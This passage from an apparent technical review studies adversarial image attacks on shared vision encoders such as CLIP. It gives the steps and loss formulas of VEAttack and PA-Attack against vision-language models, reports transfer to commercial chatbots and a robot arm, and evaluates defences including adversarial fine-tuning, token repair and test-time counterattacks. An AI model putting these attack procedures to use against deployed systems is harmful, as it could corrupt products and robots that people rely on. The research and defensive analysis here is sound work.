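VEAttack provides evidence that attacking the encoder works across several tasks. It uses the patch-token attack with the cosine loss described earlier, running 100 PGD steps of 1/255 on CLIP ViT-L/14. Mei and colleagues tested it on 500 images per task with LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and OpenFlamingo-9B. With a budget of 4/255, it lowered the three models' average CIDEr by 94.5% on COCO and 92.9% on Flickr30K. Average accuracy fell by 75.7% on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, and by 45.2% on the more general VQAv2. Their summary gives the TextVQA figure for question answering as a whole.

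The table compares the scores on each task after attacks by VEAttack and by APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size. Here, APGD had access to all of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and each APGD attack targeted one task, while VEAttack used no task. OK-VQA contains questions that need knowledge from outside the picture.

| Attack | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
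| APGD against captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD against VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD against OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

APGD did more damage than VEAttack on question answering when it targeted that task. It did less on every task it hadn't targeted, and less on captions even when it targeted them. An attacker who doesn't know what a product will do with a picture therefore loses little by attacking only the encoder, and may do more damage. A white-box method that combines several attacks was stronger than VEAttack on captions. It lowered the COCO score to 3.1, while a 50-step version of VEAttack lowered it to 5.5 at 8/255. But the combined method took about 42 hours for the full dataset, compared with 5.3 hours for that version of VEAttack.

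### Using attention to choose the target tokens

PA-Attack, the successor to VEAttack, uses attention to decide which tokens to damage, without trying to change the attention itself. It also gives the attack a direction. VEAttack only pushes features away from their original position, and Mei and colleagues found that a few tokens then come to dominate the attack. PA-Attack adds a second aim, a prototype that the features should move towards:

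1. Pass 3,000 pictures through the encoder, sort their features into 20 clusters, and average each cluster to obtain 20 prototypes.
2. For the picture under attack, choose the prototype that resembles it least.
3. Give each patch token a weight according to how much attention the class token pays to it in the encoder's middle layer.
4. Take 50 PGD steps that move the patch tokens away from their clean features and towards the prototype, with more emphasis on tokens with larger weights.
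5. Recompute the weights from the attacked picture and take another 100 steps.

The quantity to maximise is

(1/N) Σ_j w_j [−cos(v_j, v′_j) + λ cos(v′_j, p_j)]

Here v_j and v′_j are the clean and attacked features of token j, p_j is the corresponding feature of the prototype, w_j is the weight and λ is 1. The published formula for the weighted version has an extra minus sign in front, which would make the described steps move the features back towards the clean ones.

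The table compares the two attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B. POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. Its score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model finds.

| Task | Clean | VEAttack, 2/255 | PA-Attack, 2/255 | VEAttack, 4/255 | PA-Attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
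| Flickr30K captions | 77.5 | 10.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| TextVQA | 37.1 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 38.4 | 32.5 |
| POPE | 84.5 | 47.5 | 29.6 | 42.8 | 33.6 |

Across these tasks and the same three models, PA-Attack removed 75.1% of the score on average at 4/255. Its longer run, 150 steps against 100 for VEAttack, explains some but not all of its lead. In a separate comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 150 steps for each attack, PA-Attack still removed more of the score than the basic attack on all four tasks, including 86.3% versus 77.9% on TextVQA and 56.4% versus 48.8% on VQAv2.

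Attention contributed little by itself. When Mei and colleagues added only the attention weights to the basic attack, the drop in score changed by −0.5 to +2.5 percentage points. Adding only the prototype increased the drop by 1.7 to 3.8 points. Recomputing the weights after 50 steps added 5.2 points on TextVQA but at most two on the other tasks.

The weighting formula may explain the small effect. It makes each token's weight proportional to e^(20a), where a is the attention the token receives. With 256 patch tokens, the average attention is at most about 0.004. A token with twice that amount gets a weight only 8% larger than an average one, so most tokens get nearly equal weights unless a few receive several per cent of the attention.

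The attacker can build the prototypes from pictures unlike the target's. With prototypes built from scanned documents or scientific diagrams, PA-Attack still cut the average score on the two captioning tasks and TextVQA by more than 91%, compared with 92.8% for photographs.

PA-Attack was less effective on newer models, even with a larger budget of 8/255 and 300 steps. It removed an average of 38.0% of the score on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B. This average isn't directly comparable with those for older models, because the tests left out captioning, the task on which the older models lost most. But on question answering alone, Qwen3-VL lost 22% of its accuracy on questions about everyday scenes, falling from 73.3% to 57.0%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 57% on VQAv2 at the same budget. The near-total failures in the main results may therefore be more typical of models with a frozen CLIP encoder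 than of current ones.

### How far does the defect spread?

A system built on a shared encoder inherits the encoder's response to every possible perturbation. When an attack damages the encoder's features, any component added after the encoder has only those damaged features to work with. If one developer finds and repairs the weakness in their own product, the other products built on the encoder still have it. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-agnostic attacks endanger any self-supervised or multimodal system, and Mei and colleagues describe the sharing of vision backbones as a significant vulnerability.

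There is good evidence that products using the same frozen encoder weights inherit the encoder's vulnerability to adversarial attacks. This may not be true of every system built on the encoder, because three differences between products can prevent the vulnerability from carrying over.

Retraining has the clearest effect on whether attacks transfer. Full fine-tuning protected three backbones from attacks on their public versions, and attacks on CLIP transferred weakly to its detection variant, DenseCLIP. Mei and colleagues report a similar pattern for Qwen-VL, an early Alibaba model with a larger CLIP-type encoder. Qwen-VL's caption score fell only from 138.5 to 131.2 under a 16/255 perturbation computed on CLIP ViT-L/14. The researchers attribute the weak transfer mainly to the way large vision-language models adapt their encoders, but the two encoders also differ in size, so the test can't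 separate the causes. A perturbation computed on Qwen-VL's own encoder lowered the score to 19.3, so the protection didn't extend to attackers who had the adapted weights.

Products that share encoder weights can also preprocess images differently. Gemma 3 resizes pictures to 896 × 896 pixels, and for some pictures it cuts out several crops first. The 3D-aware spatial model splits a picture into up to 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels. The same photograph therefore reaches the two encoders at different scales, which can weaken an attack unless the attacker knows the preprocessing steps and includes them in the optimisation.

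Using different encoders limits how many systems a single perturbation can affect, because attacks usually transfer poorly between unrelated encoders. This offers less protection when the attacker chooses a better encoder for crafting the perturbation. Mei and colleagues repeated their transfer test with FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images to make it more robust. The table gives caption scores on COCO at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

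| Target | Clean | Attack computed on CLIP | Attack computed on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

Fooling FARE requires larger changes in the features, and Mei and colleagues suggest that these changes are less specific to one model. So a public encoder that resists attacks can help an attacker fool products that don't use it. However, the budget of 16/255 is four times the larger one in Mei and colleagues' main tests, which makes the change to the image easier to see.

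### Tests on commercial products and robots

Researchers have also attacked commercial systems without access to their weights. Mei and colleagues cite an attack on Google's former chatbot Bard, as well as M-Attack, whose developers reported success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Both attacks use perturbations that transfer from substitute models. They show that perturbations can work on closed products, but they don't establish that those products contain a public encoder or that an attacker could exploit one using exact gradients.

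The evidence for robots comes from the laboratory. Vision-language-action models turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed 18 × 18 cm patch in the workspace of a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B, an openly available model of this kind. In the runs shown in the paper, the arm mishandled objects and failed to complete its tasks. These failures alone don't show whether the image encoder or a later part of the model was responsible. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defends against adversarial patches by retraining the encoder on images that contain them.

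## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Most attempts to protect CLIP retrain its image encoder on attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training. Every training step includes its own attack:

1. Take a batch of pictures and perturb them with a few PGD steps against the encoder's current weights.
2. Update the weights so that the encoder gives the right output for the perturbed pictures.
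3. Discard these pictures and start again with a new batch, because the next attack has to fit the updated weights.

The training objective is a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every value of δ between −ε and ε

Here θ stands for the encoder's weights, x for a picture, y for its label, δ for the perturbation, ε for the budget, L for the loss and E for the average over the training pictures. The attack maximises the loss over δ, and training adjusts θ to minimise the average of that maximum. PGD finds the maximum only approximately, so an encoder can resist the training attack and still fail against a stronger one.

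TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this procedure to CLIP's zero-shot classifier, with a fixed prompt such as "This is a photo of a wolf" for each class and cross-entropy as L. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs neither labels nor text:

min_θ E[ max_δ ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f_orig(x)‖² ]

where f_orig is the original CLIP encoder, with its weights frozen. The attack pushes a picture's embedding away from its original position and the training pulls it back. A language model built on the original CLIP expects the original features, so a FARE encoder can replace CLIP without retraining the rest of the system. TeCoA lets the features drift as long as each picture still matches its class prompt.

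Both methods reduce accuracy on clean pictures, and a simple example shows why. Suppose thousands of pixel values are on average 0.002 above mid-grey in one class and 0.002 below it in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single value is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but the sum of all the values identifies the class reliably. An attacker who can change each value by up to 1/255, or about 0.004, can turn one pattern into the other. Adversarial training makes the encoder rely less on such cues, even though they help with clean pictures.

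### Accuracy on clean and attacked pictures

In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with a budget of 1/255. They then attacked it with 20 PGD steps on ImageNet and 14 other datasets. Average accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Encoder | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.90 | 7.21 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
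| TeCoA | 52.62 | 38.91 | 25.43 | 14.72 | 8.38 |
| FARE | 59.67 | 37.93 | 24.87 | 13.37 | 7.74 |
| Hierarchical fine-tuning | 62.14 | 44.34 | 27.19 | 16.05 | 9.92 |

FARE was about as robust as TeCoA and lost far less clean accuracy. Hierarchical fine-tuning, a 2026 method from the researchers who ran the comparison, did better on both measures. But no encoder reached 10% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, which is half the budget of many attacks on CLIP and DINOv2.

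Training with a larger budget improves robustness but sharply lowers clean accuracy. When Dong and colleagues trained and tested the hierarchical model at 4/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 9.92% to 19.04%, while clean accuracy fell from 62.14% to 38.75%. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, was 14.71%. A larger encoder, ViT-L, raised clean accuracy to 68.38% but raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 to only 46.40%.

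Visual prompt tuning takes less computation because it freezes the encoder and trains only a few extra input tokens. The hierarchical method trained this way reached 34.97% accuracy under attack at 1/255 and 54.70% on clean pictures, about nine and seven points lower than when the encoder is trained.

Even the best results can be too low for practical use. On one set of chest X-rays, the hierarchical method scored 0.727 on clean images and 0.563 under attack, while guessing would score 0.5.

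### Better attacks for training

The two newest methods keep the min-max procedure and change the attack inside it. Dong and colleagues found that encoders hardened with TeCoA or FARE did poorly when the attack targeted a broad class, such as "car", instead of a narrow one, such as "taxi". Their hierarchical method therefore uses a tree of classes, in which a wolf is also a canine, a carnivore and a mammal. One perturbation has to raise the classification loss at every level. The loss has a weight of 1 at the lowest level, decreasing to 1/6 at the top.

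Images have labels only for the lowest level, so the method constructs embeddings for broader classes by averaging. Averaging the embeddings of wolf pictures gives an embedding for "wolf", and averaging wolves with dogs gives one for "canine". All embeddings lie in a ball where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. The average of several points lies closer to the centre than the points themselves, so broad classes sit near the centre and narrow ones near the edge.

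Attacking all levels with one perturbation gave 44.34% robust accuracy, compared with 41.59% for attacking only the lowest level, and increased training time from 70.1 to 73.2 minutes per epoch. The method improved on the same group's 2025 method by only about half a point on both clean and attacked pictures. With five different class trees, the improvement rose to 0.8 points on clean pictures and 1.5 points on attacked ones.

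Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, changed the text that the attack uses. They first attacked pictures of six kinds of animal by lowering their similarity to "A photo of a {label}", and every attack succeeded by that measure. When they compared the same pictures with richer descriptions, such as one that describes a platypus as a beaver with a duck's bill, only 64.8% of the attacks had lowered the similarity. When they also compared parts of each picture with such descriptions, the figure fell to 28.6%, which shows that many of the perturbations depended on the wording of the prompt.

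Their method, SAFT, uses a language model to write many descriptions of each class and keeps the ones closest to the class's meaning, which removes invented details. The attack then alters the picture to lower its average similarity to the remaining descriptions, and the encoder trains on the altered picture. SAFT raised average robust accuracy on 15 datasets by at least 3.85 points over earlier methods and had the second-highest clean accuracy. This gain can't be compared directly with the hierarchical method's, because Dong and colleagues' average includes ImageNet, the dataset they trained on.

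### Protection for other tasks

A shared encoder also needs protection on tasks other than classification. Dong and colleagues replaced the image encoder in BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, with hardened encoders and attacked the result, probably at their default budget of 1/255. With FARE, the score for finding captions fell from 82.1 on clean pictures to 49.7 under attack, and the CIDEr score for writing captions fell from 93.2 to 54.3. The hierarchical encoder did better on both tasks, with scores of 85.9 on clean pictures and 55.4 under attack for finding captions, and 98.3 and 58.9 for writing them. Both encoders kept more than half of their clean performance, but the comparison didn't include an unprotected BLIP, so it doesn't show how much of this was due to the hardening.

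Mei and colleagues included the original CLIP in a harder test. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B three versions of its encoder and attacked the patch tokens with a budget of 8/255. The hardened versions had been through adversarial training at 4/255. These are the CIDEr scores for COCO captions:

| Attack computed on | LLaVA with original CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
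| Original CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

Hardening lowered the score on clean pictures by 27 points with TeCoA and 13 with FARE. FARE's smaller drop fits its aim of preserving the original features. Under the attack on the model's own encoder, TeCoA scored 25.3 and FARE 48.6, compared with 3.7 without hardening. The attacked scores come from 500 pictures and the clean ones from the full dataset, which may be why one attack appears to improve TeCoA's score.

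The figure of 48.6 overstates how well FARE resists attack. Perturbations computed on TeCoA lowered the FARE system's score to 25.1. An attacker with FARE's exact weights should be able to do at least as much damage, so the white-box attack missed stronger perturbations within the same budget. That attack turns the patch tokens as far as possible from their original direction, which need not be the change that damages captions most. OpenFlamingo-9B showed the same pattern, scoring 36.4 after the attack computed on FARE and 22.6 after the one computed on TeCoA.

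Segmentation may benefit less. TeCoA's loss depends only on the image embedding, so it doesn't directly constrain CLIP's final patch tokens, which a segmentation head may use. In the 2024 benchmark that includes EmbedAttack, adversarial fine-tuning methods previously tested only on classification substantially reduced both clean and robust performance on other tasks. High robust accuracy on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that an encoder is safe to use for segmentation or depth estimation.

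### Hardened encoders help transfer attacks

A side effect of hardening is that perturbations computed on a hardened encoder can damage other models. In the captioning results, perturbations computed on TeCoA or FARE did serious damage to the original CLIP, although those computed on the original hardly affected the hardened encoders. On models with other encoders, TeCoA perturbations did almost as much damage as FARE perturbations. At 16/255, the TeCoA perturbations left MiniGPT-4 with a caption score of 11.0 and Qwen-VL with 102.7.

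To explain this, Mei and colleagues tracked how far patch tokens moved over 100 attack steps. Perturbations computed on FARE moved the original CLIP's tokens a long way early in the attack, but perturbations computed on CLIP barely moved FARE's tokens throughout. This fits their view that fooling FARE takes larger and less model-specific changes.

Mei and colleagues consider defence against such transfer attacks unsolved. An attacker who has the target's exact weights gains no advantage from the hardened encoder, since the direct attack on CLIP left a score of only 3.7.

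### Finding and changing suspicious tokens

An adversarial patch affects only a few tokens, so a defence can try to find those tokens and change them. *STRAP-ViT* does this without any retraining:

1. Convert each patch token into a set of positive numbers that sum to one, by applying a softmax to its components.
2. Compare the result with a reference for the same position, averaged over clean pictures.
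3. Select the tokens that differ most from their references.
4. Apply a random selection of three operations to each selected token, in random order, and pass all the tokens on to the attention layers.

The operations limit the token's length, shrink and shift it, or put it through another softmax. The comparison in step 2 uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2

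Here p is the token's distribution, q is the reference distribution, and H is entropy, which is high when a distribution's values are similar and low when one dominates. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and at most log 2, or about 0.69. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), it is about 0.10. STRAP-ViT uses the square root of the divergence as the token's anomaly score.

The defence lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures only slightly, from 80.5% to 80.1%. A 50 × 50 adversarial patch, which covers 5% of the picture, reduced the unprotected model's accuracy to 1.2% and the protected model's to 78.3%. With DINOv2, the protected model kept 83.8% accuracy, the same as the unprotected model on clean pictures.

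The paper summarises its results as within 2% to 3% of clean accuracy, but some were further away. Accuracy was 76.1% against GDPA, which generates a new patch for each picture, and 73.4% against five patches at once. Some figures also look unreliable, since three sets of results for multi-patch attacks are identical to the single-patch GDPA results and one accuracy is 100.3%.

STRAP-ViT is designed to cover at least half of the adversarial patch, yet it changes as few as two tokens. Two 16 × 16 tokens can cover at most 32% of a 40 × 40 patch. For a patch that size, the defence either changes more tokens or works with less coverage than the paper claims is necessary.

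This approach doesn't suit the faint perturbations that Silva and colleagues or Pulfer and colleagues use. These perturbations alter every token slightly, so changing the two to eight most unusual tokens would leave nearly 190 attacked tokens in place. Changing every token would destroy the picture's content.

### Counterattacks at test time

Some defences leave the encoder unchanged and alter each picture just before classification. Test-Time Counterattack (TTC) uses PGD to add a second perturbation, which moves the picture's embedding as far as possible from its current position and is meant to undo the attack. Because the correct class is unknown at this stage, TTC can't steer the embedding towards it.

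Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, argue that TTC searches too narrow a range of directions. Their method, DOC, adds a small random component at right angles to the gradient, and uses momentum to carry information from one step to the next. It takes four steps within a budget of 4/255. They attacked CLIP ViT-B/32 with ten PGD steps at 4/255 and averaged accuracy over 16 datasets:

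| Defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51 | 0.06 |
| TeCoA | 35.57 | 10.15 |
| FARE | 46.23 | 3.78 |
| TTC | 55.63 | 21.22 |
| DOC | 58.26 | 31.02 |

At 1/255, DOC was 46.04% accurate under attack, slightly more than hierarchical fine-tuning was on a similar group of datasets. TeCoA and FARE look weaker here than in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, partly because Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned them on the smaller Tiny ImageNet.

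Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about three points on average, but the change varied widely between datasets. It fell from 59.72% to 41.91% on ImageNet and from 87.35% to 74.05% on a dataset of pets, but rose by ten points on satellite pictures. DOC also slows every classification, because each picture needs several extra passes through the encoder and four gradient computations. Adversarial fine-tuning requires a lot of computation during training but adds none afterwards.

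To spare clean pictures, DOC adds random noise to the input several times and measures how much the embedding turns. The counterattack then receives the weight

w = σ(γ(τ − s))

where s is one minus the average cosine similarity, τ is a threshold, γ sets how sharp the transition is, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With τ = 0.17 and γ = 100, a score of 0.12 gives a weight of 0.99 and a score of 0.22 gives 0.01. The formula therefore applies the counterattack to embeddings that barely move, but Jiang and colleagues describe a large movement as the sign of an attack.

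The mistake is probably in the description rather than the formula. In the supplement to *Diversifying Counterattacks*, raising the threshold made CLIP more robust and eventually reduced clean accuracy. Both effects are expected if a higher threshold strengthens the counterattack, as it does in the formula.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attack computed on an unprotected model can fail against a defended one only because it didn't account for the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can include it in the optimisation. If the defence applies a transformation D to the picture, the attacker runs PGD on the loss L(f(D(x + δ)), y) instead of L(f(x + δ), y). If D is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many samples of D, a technique called expectation over transformation.

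Resizing and flipping are weak defences, even though Pulfer and colleagues found that both stopped their perturbations from working. A resized pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, so gradients pass through the operation. A random flip has only two outcomes, and the attacker can optimise for both. SGA already resizes pictures during the attack to improve transfer. Simple input changes may stop a careless attacker with few drawbacks, but they shouldn't count as protection against an informed one.

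Adversarial fine-tuning is the easiest defence to test properly because it adds no separate component, so an ordinary white-box attack on the new weights tests the whole defence. Dong and colleagues tested their models this way with PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They also used attacks that change both the text and the image. SGA, the strongest of these, left the hierarchical model with 31.13% accuracy and FARE with 24.87%. The captioning results for FARE show that even a white-box test can miss the most damaging perturbations.

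STRAP-ViT also tests an informed attacker, who keeps the patch's divergence within the highest value found among clean tokens and optimises the patch to survive all three operations. This attack lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean level, much more than the loss in the main results. The paper doesn't give separate figures for each model or say how many random choices it averaged over. The three operations can be selected and ordered in only 15 ways, so a more thorough attack on the random part seems feasible.

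Jiang and colleagues don't report an attack that includes DOC in its optimisation, although they acknowledge that such attacks can defeat earlier test-time defences. Their results also suggest that the attacks they used ignored the defence. In one comparison, TTC's accuracy was 21.4% under PGD and 22.0% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. For DOC, they report 17.1% under AutoAttack in one place and 25.9% in another. DOC's 31% is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against an attacker who accounts for the defence, and the actual accuracy could be much lower.

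### What hardening does to attention

It is unclear whether adversarial training makes attention itself harder to disrupt. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a ViT-B/16 before and after fine-tuning. Despite the title, they fine-tuned it on images with Gaussian blur or random noise rather than on optimised attacks, so they studied what Pulfer and colleagues call robustness, not security.

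Training on strong blur raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, but it didn't help with noise, and training on noise didn't help with blur. The fine-tuned models also arrived at the correct class in earlier layers. To see how widely attention spreads, the researchers computed the entropy of each row of attention weights:

H = −Σ_j A_j log A_j

For 197 tokens, attention entropy ranges from 0, when one token receives all the attention, to about 5.3, when all receive the same amount. Fine-tuning on blur changed the difference in entropy between clean and blurred pictures, and the researchers suggest that it helped the model focus on specific parts of a blurred picture. Fine-tuning on noise had a smaller effect, mostly in layers 2 to 5.

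They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's output as a small number of active features, to compare clean and blurred pictures. Fine-tuning barely changed how similar their features were. This suggests that the model became more accurate without learning very different features, but the test covered only one late layer. The test also can't show what TeCoA or FARE does to attention, because an optimised perturbation affects a model very differently from blur.

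A direct test would attack a hardened encoder with an attention loss. The attacks used on TeCoA, FARE, hierarchical fine-tuning, STRAP-ViT and DOC in these experiments target class probabilities, similarity to text or the direction of patch tokens, not attention. FARE would be a good first target, because its training protects the image embedding and it is unclear whether this also makes attention between patch tokens more stable. The test should use losses on both the attention logits and the attention weights. If hardening saturates the softmax, a loss on the weights could fail because it has no useful gradient, even if an attacker could still redirect attention through the logits.
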